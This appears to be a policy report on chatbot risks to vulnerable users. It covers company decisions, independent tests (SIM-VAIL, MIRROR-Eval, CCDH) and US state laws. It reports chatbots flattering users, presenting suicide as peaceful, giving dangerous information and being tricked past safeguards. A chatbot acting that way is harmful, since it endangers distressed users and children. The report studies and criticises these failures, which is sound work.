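OpenAI's age prediction system reportedly mistook 12% of minors for adults, and an adult mode would depend on that system to keep children out. An assessor would ask what error rate OpenAI was prepared to accept, and whether it chose that limit before or after seeing the 12% figure.

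### Why didn't the warnings change the decisions?

A company may fail to measure a risk, measure it but give the result too little weight, or know about it when nobody has a duty to act. Several of these cases involve more than one kind of failure.

| Case | Not measured | Given too little weight | No duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No release test for sycophancy (admitted) | Expert testers' doubts (admitted) | Personality problems did not automatically block a launch (admitted) |
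| Meta's companions | Unclear | Safety staff's warnings about minors (alleged) | Safety staff could advise, but Zuckerberg decided (alleged) |
| Adam Raine | Self-harm safeguards in long conversations before launch (alleged) | Requests for more testing time (alleged) | Hundreds of flags without an intervention (alleged) |
| Tumbler Ridge | Second account went undetected (admitted) | Reviewers saw no imminent danger (admitted) | Staff could ban an account without reporting it (admitted) |
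| Adult content | Unclear | Advisers' objections and errors in age prediction (reported) | The council was only advisory (admitted) |

The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI could add a test for sycophancy, and it says it has. More testing would not have changed the Tumbler Ridge decision, because the system had already found the account and people had read it. In that case, OpenAI needed better criteria, and perhaps a rule that a second person must review any decision not to report a user banned for violence.

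Giving a warning too little weight is the hardest failure to correct, because managers sometimes need to overrule their staff. If any tester could stop a release by saying that a model felt wrong, OpenAI might never release one. A company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which results will stop a launch, and by requiring anyone who overrules a warning to write down why. These steps make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result.

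### Hindsight and selective disclosure

The companies have a reasonable defence. People who know a decision ended badly tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Lawsuits strengthen this bias, because plaintiffs look for the most damaging messages among thousands and have no reason to quote the staff who thought a product was safe.

The GPT-4o testers' comments may be an example. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year. The testers' comments that the April update felt slightly off would have been a poor reason to stop it if they had said the same about all five, but a much stronger warning if they had said so only once. OpenAI's account does not include this comparison, though the company could presumably make it from its records.

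The fair way to judge OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account is to compare the account with others the company had banned for similar reasons. If reviewers had seen hundreds of equally disturbing accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, the decision was a difficult judgement with a terrible outcome. It is much harder to defend if this account stood out.

A rule change described in the Raine complaint is a clearer example of an ordinary trade-off that looks worse in hindsight. The family's lawyers say that OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, and dropped this rule in May 2024 to keep users engaged. But the old guideline they quote covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which doesn't include every mention of suicidal feelings. Under the new guidance, ChatGPT was supposed to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek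 support and provide crisis resources. Many clinicians might prefer that to a flat refusal, which could leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" is more questionable, because it might keep someone talking to a chatbot when they urgently need help from a person.

But hindsight doesn't explain everything. OpenAI published its criticism of its own GPT-4o release within days of withdrawing the model and months before the Raines sued. In New Mexico, Meta's experts argued that studies had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. The judge acknowledged that Meta's platforms have real benefits and that other companies share responsibility for the harm, but he ruled against Meta. No comparable ruling supports the allegations about Meta's companion chatbots.

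Companies also choose what to disclose. Meta publishes reports on how often content breaks its rules, but an expert witness testified that these measure the company's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The court found the reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users. Good decisions are also less visible, because a company that cancels a dangerous feature rarely announces it. The public record therefore probably makes internal checks look less effective than they are, although it can't show by how much.

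In the Raine case, the excerpts each side chose can at least be compared with the full conversations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts should show what ChatGPT wrote after each time it referred Adam to help, but only OpenAI's internal records can show whether anyone at the company saw the flags.

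## What do independent tests of chatbots find?

Independent testers have repeatedly got chatbots to give harmful replies to people in distress, but failure rates differ widely between products, and newer models from most large companies do better than older ones. Outsiders can run these tests without a company's records or permission because they need only an account or paid access to the model.

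Two studies from 2026 are especially detailed. In both, one AI model played distressed users and another scored the chatbots' replies.

### Thirty kinds of user and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, which appeared in February 2026, introduced SIM-VAIL, a test that uses simulated users. Each user has one of five vulnerabilities and one of six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The intents are to have a belief confirmed, get permission for something risky, find reassurance, become close to the chatbot, play down symptoms, and glorify them. For example, the user with psychosis who wants closeness distrusts family and doctors and treats the chatbot as the only one who tells the truth.

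Three psychiatrists wrote the 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and was told to stay in character while drawing the chatbot into a mistake. Claude could not ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each profile three times on each model, which produced 810 conversations with a median of eight exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored every conversation on 13 measures relevant to mental health. The main measure was "concerning behaviour", scored from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

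Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with OCD the least. The most dangerous user intents were glorifying an extreme state, becoming close to the chatbot, and getting help with something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02 (± 0.45). Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

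The researchers also simulated mentally healthy users with the same six intents. The chatbots' replies to these users were less concerning, so pushy questions alone do not explain the results for vulnerable users.

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. To see whether an early correction would help, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in 482 conversations with a safer one and let each conversation continue. Scores over the next five exchanges were about 0.4 points lower than without the change. A company could use this finding to justify checking replies before it sends them, but one correction clearly would not be enough.

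### How far can the SIM-VAIL scores be trusted?

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* compared its automated scores with ratings of 375 exchanges by 27 doctors in Britain and the United States. The doctors' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between two doctors who rated the same exchange was only 0.41. The automated judge therefore predicted a doctor's opinion about as well as another doctor would, but that is a low standard. Random disagreement affects an average over 90 conversations less than it affects the score for a single reply.

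"Clinically validated" may also suggest more psychiatric expertise than the check involved. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty: six were general practitioners, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist. A psychiatrist scored 270 whole conversations, and his scores matched the automated judge's much more closely, but he had helped design the study and so probably shared its criteria for a bad reply.

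The doctors found 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. But they saw one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation developed as a real one would.

Model judges can be biased too. When the researchers had four of the tested models act as judges, the models scored their own replies 0.9 points more leniently than the other judges did. The main results avoid this problem because the judge, Opus 4.5, was not one of the nine chatbots tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored best, was tested in conversations where it also played the user. When the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9 (lower is better). That is still better than GPT-5's 3.02, but they did not retest the other eight models this way, so the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

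Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the researchers. Its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among those tested.

### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the products that people use, whereas SIM-VAIL tested models through their programming interfaces. All but one of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, so the study also shows that a government agency can run such a test without the companies' help.

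The MIRROR-Eval test uses six simulated people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each has two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan, and one with a plan that includes a method or a time. Clinicians treat the move from thoughts to planning as critical because the person needs urgent help and may start asking for information that would make an attempt more dangerous.

The researchers collected ten conversations of 20 exchanges for each person, stage and product, or 960 in all, using the versions available between May and July 2026. An open Google model, Gemma 3 27B, played the users. GPT-5.4 judged each conversation on three dimensions:

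1. How serious the user's risk was at each point, on five levels from none to a suicide attempt.
2. Whether the chatbot recognised the risk fully, partly or not at all.
3. What the chatbot did about it. The judge looked for nine harmful behaviours, or "red flags", such as discouraging professional care or presenting suicide as peaceful. It also looked for seven protective ones, such as referring the user to a crisis service.

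One reply could receive several red flags. The table shows the average number of red flags per conversation and the share of conversations with at least five. Character.AI appears three times because the researchers tested three of its characters.

| Product | Average red flags | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 16 | 85% |
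| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15 | 93% |
| Replika | 12 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 10% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. Grok raised the general chatbots' average considerably; the other three averaged about 2.7. Grok had the same average as Replika, a companion app, so a regulator that inspected only products sold for companionship would have missed one of the worst performers.

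The companion apps did much worse once the user had a plan. Their average rose from about 11 red flags to 19, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 71% of the planning conversations, a companion app presented suicide as normal or peaceful, encouraged a step towards it, or gave dangerous information. When the widow said she was about to end her life, Replika wished her a peaceful night. The companion apps referred users to crisis help in only 18% of the planning conversations, while the general chatbots did so in 97%.

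A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply unsafely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still received at least five red flags in 83%. It would have scored well on an evaluation that measured only whether a chatbot noticed the danger.

The companion apps produced an average of 29 red flags with the widow who had a plan, nearly twice as many as with the 13-year-old girl at the same stage. Companies' public commitments on teenagers would not protect the widow, because she is an adult.

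### How certain are the MIRROR-Eval results?

Liao and colleagues do not give a margin of error for the averages of 15.1 and 5.0, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and their statistical tests support a real difference between the companion apps and each general chatbot. Smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Sonnet 5 had five or more red flags in 12 of 120 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 120 conversations also came from only 12 scenarios, so a different set of simulated people might have produced a different ranking.

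The bigger uncertainty is how accurately GPT-5.4 classified the transcripts. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them. In one conversation, Grok told the 13-year-old, "You're allowed to cry and wish you could vanish," and gave her two crisis lines. GPT-5.4 marked this as validating a harmful belief, although the definition requires active agreement, not just empathy. If it often made that mistake, the counts would be too high for chatbots that respond warmly.

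GPT-5.4 might also have favoured GPT-5.5, because OpenAI made both. SIM-VAIL found no general leniency towards models from the judge's own company, which somewhat reduces this concern.

### Tests by campaign groups and reviewers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter rules for technology companies, has tested ChatGPT several times. For CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers posed as three 13-year-olds: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one interested in alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* explains that the researchers used 20 prompts for each child and sent all 60 to the model 20 times through its programming interface. They classified 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful.

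The repetition shows how consistently ChatGPT failed on those prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about other prompts than testing 1,200 different prompts would have been. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

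CCDH later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and GPT-4o in 52. CCDH concluded that GPT-5 was more dangerous, but the evidence for this is weak. If the responses were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The models differed far more clearly in how often they encouraged further prompts. In slides for CCDH, Kaun (2026) reports that GPT-5 did so in 99% of responses and GPT-4o in 9%.

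In November 2026, CCDH reported that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when researchers used simple tricks to get around its safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. The fall from 53% in CCDH's earlier test to 41% is evidence of progress only if CCDH used the same prompts and definition of harm both times.

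Common Sense Media relies more on clinicians. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its staff and psychiatrists from Stanford tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using teenagers' accounts where the companies offered them. The chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide much better than before. But in longer conversations, they missed signs of psychosis, mania and eating disorders that emerged gradually.

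Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. The apps were often no safer than general chatbots, though the testers found a safer approach among them.

For its October 2026 assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute repeated tests it had run before the launch, in July and early August. It used the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, so the results from before and after the launch can be compared. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made and fell below the institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms.

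The institute also found that some protections got worse after the launch. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, so the new model could explain some of the decline. To separate its effect from that of the teenagers' settings, OpenAI would need to run the prompts on the new model with those settings on and then off.

### The companies' objections

According to Futurism, OpenAI objected that CCDH had compared GPT-5 and GPT-4o through the programming interface and not in ChatGPT itself. Transluce later found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps, which weakens the objection. The objection is much stronger for features that depend on an account, such as age prediction, parental alerts and a companion's memory, because testers cannot check them through the programming interface alone.

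Companies also say that the results are out of date. OpenAI pointed out that CCDH's comparison did not reflect the improvements it made in early October 2025, and OpenAI had indeed replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. Harrison Dupré reports in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that Meta responded to Common Sense Media's 2025 report by saying that the testing predated its updates. Such updates may be a good reason not to apply the results to the current product, but they don't answer the claim that teenagers were using an unsafe version until then.

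Every test in this table dated quickly.

| Test | What the testers used | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH, August 2025 | GPT-4o, in ChatGPT and through the interface | OpenAI released GPT-5 that month |
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | Four chatbots, through their apps | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 |
| SIM-VAIL, February 2026 | Nine models, through the interface | Four of the five developers had newer models in use by July 2026 |
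| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Six products, through their public interfaces | OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 in August, before the study appeared |

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the institute's October 2026 findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. OpenAI may be partly right about parental alerts, which can take hours to activate on a new account. But a parent who links an account would reasonably expect the alerts to work immediately, so the delay is also a weakness in the product.

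Testers also have interests. As a campaign group, CCDH has an incentive to choose prompts that produce striking failures, and it says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The institute takes money from the technology industry, including some of the companies it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. A regulator can address both problems by asking for the prompts, the complete replies and the scoring rules, and repeating part of the test.

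### What can a regulator learn from outside tests?

A single confirmed transcript can disprove an absolute claim, such as a company's statement that its chatbot never engages in sexual role-play with minors. Unlike system cards, outside tests can also compare products, as long as they use the same simulated users and the same judge for each one.

An outside test cannot show how often a chatbot fails in real use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of test conversations. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the test, the chatbot fails about 400 times in every million conversations. If only one in 100,000 does, it fails about four times. Estimating how many real conversations resemble the test requires chat logs, which only the company has.

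The simulated users in SIM-VAIL were trying to make the chatbot fail, unlike most real users. The researchers call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles cannot cover every kind of vulnerable person. They are right that the test will miss some dangers, but the failures it did find may be less common in ordinary use than in the test.

If a company trains its model on published test conversations, a higher score may not mean a safer product. SIM-VAIL's transcripts and instructions are public, while Liao and colleagues restrict theirs to verified researchers. A regulator that plans to repeat a test should probably keep some of the scenarios secret.

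Testers also cannot tell what a company knew or whether it skipped a safeguard. Replika may have replied to the widow as it did because nobody had tested for that situation, because managers had seen the problem and released the product anyway, or because a classifier had failed that day. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the failures came from training, instructions, product design or something else. A regulator would need the company's records to find out.

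However, once a regulator has sent a company a dated transcript of a dangerous reply from an outside test, the company can no longer say it was unaware of the problem. The regulator can then ask for the company's earlier tests of that version of the chatbot, and later repeat the conversation to see whether the company has fixed the problem.

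## What must companies assess and have audited under US state law?

California's Adam's Law has the most detailed American rules on how chatbot companies must assess and audit risks to children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill (SB) 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must document a risk assessment before they release a new one. The largest companies must also commission an independent audit by January 2029. New York and Colorado also passed chatbot laws in 2026, but these rely on bans, safeguards and reports.

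Accounts of Adam's Law often conflict because legislators rewrote it several times. For example, *SB 1119*, by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, examines a draft that required annual audits. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires an audit every two years.

### Which companies does Adam's Law cover?

The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general chatbots as well as companion apps. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game bots, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide only for study or work.

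An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it determines ages and keeps children out, it only has to publish a description of its age checks. Anthropic, which restricts Claude.ai to adults, might do this, but asking users to confirm that they are 18 would probably not be enough. When a phone or app store can't supply an age, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft regulations under that law allow facial age estimation and government ID but don't allow self-declaration.

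The law is less clear about a company that protects everyone without determining ages. The duties to assess and audit apply to operators that allow child users "once age has been determined", so such a company could argue that it is exempt. Legislators probably did not intend to exempt it.

### The four covered harms

Operators must assess four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

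1. Physical or financial harm, if it is reasonably foreseeable.
2. Psychological or emotional harm, if it is reasonably foreseeable and would be severe for "a reasonable child".
3. A highly offensive breach of a child's legal right to privacy.
4. Unlawful discrimination.

The "reasonable child" test could exclude some of the children who most need protection. Suppose a chatbot congratulates a 15-year-old on losing weight. Most teenagers would not be harmed, but one who is recovering from anorexia might relapse. If courts interpret "reasonable" as "average", her distress may not count as a covered harm. The physical effects of the relapse could still count, because the test applies only to psychological and emotional harm. A separate rule also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from encouraging disordered eating.

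### What must the risk assessment contain?

An operator must complete the assessment before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. Substantial modifications include any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. If OpenAI keeps releasing models as often as it did between August and November 2026, it could need four assessments in four months. However, one assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment it wrote for another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar. A chatbot already available in July 2027 needs no assessment until the operator substantially modifies it.

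The assessment must include:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm;
- a general description of the methods, citing the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted;
- a description of any evaluations that did not rely on public benchmarks;
- if the operator used only public benchmarks, a justification for not running other evaluations;
- a description of any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that the operator consulted when it developed new methods.

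The required justification is probably the most useful of these. Any company can run a public benchmark, so it can't cover one app's own characters, memory and notifications. A companion app company that relied on a public self-harm test would have to explain why it hadn't tested its own "best friend" character with a distressed 14-year-old. But the law doesn't define a good explanation, and a company might write only that it lacked the staff.

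The list omits much of what makes a risk assessment useful. The June 2026 draft listed factors to weigh, including the likelihood of harm and data from actual use, but legislators dropped them. The final law also does not require an estimate of residual risk or the name of the person who approved the release. Because of the word "any" in the first item, an operator that had never tested for one of the harms could argue that it had no results to summarise.

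The operator must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk to children that the assessment identifies. This duty to act was missing in several of the cases where companies' own checks had found a problem. But it also gives companies a reason to identify as few risks as possible.

### Safety policies, default settings and crises

Operators that admit children must publish a child safety policy. It describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to covered harms, how the company identifies children, and how it meets the law's rules on data, advertising, default settings and crises.

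Those rules are much more specific than the requirements for the assessment. By default, a child's notifications must be off, a single session can last no more than an hour, and daily use of the operator's companion chatbots can't exceed two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. Memory of past conversations must also be off by default, but operators can turn it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if the operators have effective controls, such as ones that prevent the chatbot from returning to high-risk topics.

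Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By January 2028, and every two years afterwards, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

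Under the final text of California's chatbot law, when an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. A company could therefore comply without building a system of parental alerts, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

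An operator must preserve evidence once it has notified a parent, or once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. It must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form, and it can't delete the account during that time. If it has not yet told a parent, it must do so where practicable.

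These records could settle disputes like the one over Adam Raine's messages, but they will be incomplete. If an operator connects a child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent, a literal reading of the duty suggests it doesn't have to preserve the conversation unless it learns of a death or serious injury. The records will also exclude most crises that the operator's classifiers missed, and an auditor needs records of those crises to measure how often the safeguards fail.

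### When is an audit due, and what does it cover?

An operator whose chatbot is already available must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, and then another every two years. An operator that launches a chatbot after that date must have it audited before launch. Between July 2027 and the end of 2028, companies can therefore release chatbots to children based on assessments that nobody outside the company has checked. As with risk assessments, one audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit for another law can count if its scope is substantially similar.

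An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Because that finding could delay the launch, the operator has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk has not increased.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how difficult this judgement could be. On self-harm, the model did worse than its predecessor with simulated users, but slightly better in the separate under-18 test and no worse in experiments with real users. One assessor could reasonably call that an increased risk to children and another could call the evidence mixed, and the law has no rule for deciding between them.

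The audit examines the internal controls, processes and systems that an operator needs to comply with the law. The auditor's report must describe:

- the operator's policies and practices for meeting each requirement;
- the measures it took to reduce risks to children, with documentation of the tests it ran to see whether they worked;
- its internal controls for the children's safeguards and for the limits on data and advertising;
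- any material departures from the law and the reasons for them;
- a detailed assessment of those controls, including whether the operator has appointed senior staff to be responsible for them and given them enough power.

The last requirement addresses a weakness in several of the cases above, in which safety staff could advise against a release but not stop it. An auditor could ask whether the head of youth safety has ever tried to delay a launch, and what happened. The requirement to document tests is also valuable. If a company relied on a classifier that supposedly caught 90% of self-harm disclosures, the auditor would need to see the test that produced that number.

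The auditor does not have to run new tests on the chatbot. The law gives auditors access to all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, but no explicit right to interview staff or experiment with the product. The operator can require the auditor to read documents on the operator's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The operator must keep the documents and an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it offers the chatbot and for five years afterward.

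### Which version of the audit section applies?

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, the day before Adam's Law. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the shorter version, which relies on AB 1405, applies.

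The timetable, the main contents of the audit and the retention periods are the same in both versions. The longer version, which does not apply, also bars financial ties between operator and auditor and forbids the operator from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. It requires the auditor's report to list the people involved, conflicts of interest, the method and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The official summary printed with Adam's Law still mentions this certification, although the applicable version does not require it.

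AB 1405 covers most of the missing matters for registered auditors, but it requires only a signed statement, not one made under penalty of perjury. The registration requirement begins on 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits. An operator that finishes its audit in 2028 may therefore avoid the detailed rules on independence, although Adam's Law still defines the auditor as an independent third party.

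### Who sees the results?

The operator must send the state's Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving the audit. The summary covers all five subjects of the audit report, and a responsible officer must attest that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days, the operator must also publish a high-level summary on its website.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", a term the law does not define. The operator then has 30 business days to supply it and can redact trade secrets and private information if it gives a reason. The report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

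The Attorney General may thus need grounds for suspicion before seeing the document most likely to provide them. An accurate summary can still omit the most revealing details, such as how many failures the phrase "some delays in crisis referral" covers. Grounds could also come from a whistleblower, an outside test, or the public complaints system that the Attorney General must open by January 2028.

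Until 2032, the audit section exempts operators whose gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. This spares small firms a potentially large bill, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the companion apps did much worse on average than the general chatbots. Small companion apps that admit children must still assess their risks and follow the safety rules, but they don't need an independent audit while the exemption lasts.

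### Penalties and lawsuits

The Attorney General and certain other public prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that left notifications on for 10,000 Californian children could owe up to $50 million if it was negligent, or $150 million if the violation was intentional. The penalty for a missing or careless risk assessment is much harder to calculate, because someone would have to establish how many children the failure affected.

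Families can sue if a violation of the crisis, safeguard, default-setting, disclosure or harmful-output rules causes a child actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. They can't sue under Adam's Law merely because a company assessed its risks badly or skipped an audit. If they could obtain a poor assessment, though, it might help them show that the company had not taken reasonable measures.

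### What Adam's Law leaves out

Adults are the largest group that the law omits. Operators don't have to assess risks to anyone 18 or older, even though an adult who is manic or planning suicide can be in as much danger as a teenager.

The operator also does not have to publish its risk assessment or routinely file it with the state. The summary it sends to the Attorney General describes the audit, not the assessment. If an operator is exempt from audits, people outside the company might never read its assessment unless there is an investigation or a lawsuit.

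The law also sets no numerical standard of safety. Operators must take "reasonable" measures, but the text does not specify what share of crises a classifier must catch or how many harmful replies are too many. A company could meet a fixed pass mark just by choosing easier test conversations. But without any standard, an auditor could find that a company had followed all its procedures even if its chatbot often gave dangerous replies.

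### What protects adults in California?

California's main rule protecting adults as well as minors is SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A company can't operate a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. If a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

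Liao and colleagues tested companion apps after SB 243 took effect and found that the apps usually failed to refer simulated users with a suicide plan to crisis help. This suggests that having a protocol is not enough. It doesn't prove that the companies broke Californian law, because nearly all the researchers work for a Singaporean agency and an app may behave differently in different places. But it is a reason to check whether the protocols work, and SB 243 doesn't require an independent audit.

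SB 243 also had a few rules for users the operator knew to be minors, including a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes these rules, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the stricter replacements begin on 1 July, which appears to leave a six-month gap in the rules for children.

### New York's bans and Colorado's reports

New York's law takes a different approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from providing "unsafe" features to minors and lists 12 kinds, which fall roughly into four groups:

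- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that the chatbot is human or has emotions, claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, deceiving minors about its mechanical nature, or simulating companionship in other ways that the Attorney General identifies by regulation.
- **Emotional engagement:** flattery or sycophancy, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and putting engagement ahead of safety.
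- **Personal information:** using what a minor disclosed about health or private matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Dangerous content:** promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; and sexually explicit material.

Many of these bans are easy to check from outside the company. If a chatbot tells a tester with a minor's account that it loves her, the transcript is strong evidence of a violation, whatever the company wrote in its policies. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

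However, the ban on using old disclosures could make children less safe, because a chatbot may need an earlier mention of self-harm to recognise the danger in an ambiguous message. On its face, the law would prevent OpenAI from using its safety summaries for this purpose with minors in New York. California avoids the problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory.

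The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), signed in May, covers publicly available AI services that mainly simulate human conversation. It requires operators to estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to AI, and maintain a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. For known minors, operators must also prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and can't offer rewards for using the service more.

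According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), operators must report on their suicide protocols every year from July 2027, and the state must publish the reports. The legislature's analysts expect that collecting, reviewing and publishing the reports will add only minimally to the Department of Law's workload and need no new funding. That suggests the state does not plan to verify the reports in any depth.

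| | Adam's Law (California) | SB 243 (California) | S. 9051-B (New York) | HB 26-1263 (Colorado) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Children | All, after Adam's Law deletes the rules for minors | Children | All, with extra rules for children |
| Risk assessment | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | By 2029, then every two years; smaller operators exempt until 2032 | No | No | No |
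| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol, with a parental alert or direct access to a helpline | Protocol with crisis referral | Ban on promoting or facilitating either | Protocol with crisis referral |
| Regular report to the state | Summary of each audit | Annual report | No | Annual report, which the state publishes |
| Main duties begin | July 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

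### Do the laws ask too much of companies?

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of Adam's Law, mainly because it was unclear. The coalition argued that some duties seemed to extend to adults and that the definitions of privacy harm and discrimination should refer to existing law. It also objected to sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups. Legislators largely accepted these points.

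They kept the "reasonable child" test, despite the coalition's argument that children's resilience varies too much for anyone to apply it consistently. The coalition has a point, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same conversation would severely harm a reasonable 13-year-old. An operator could reduce the uncertainty by writing down its own definition, with examples, before testing.

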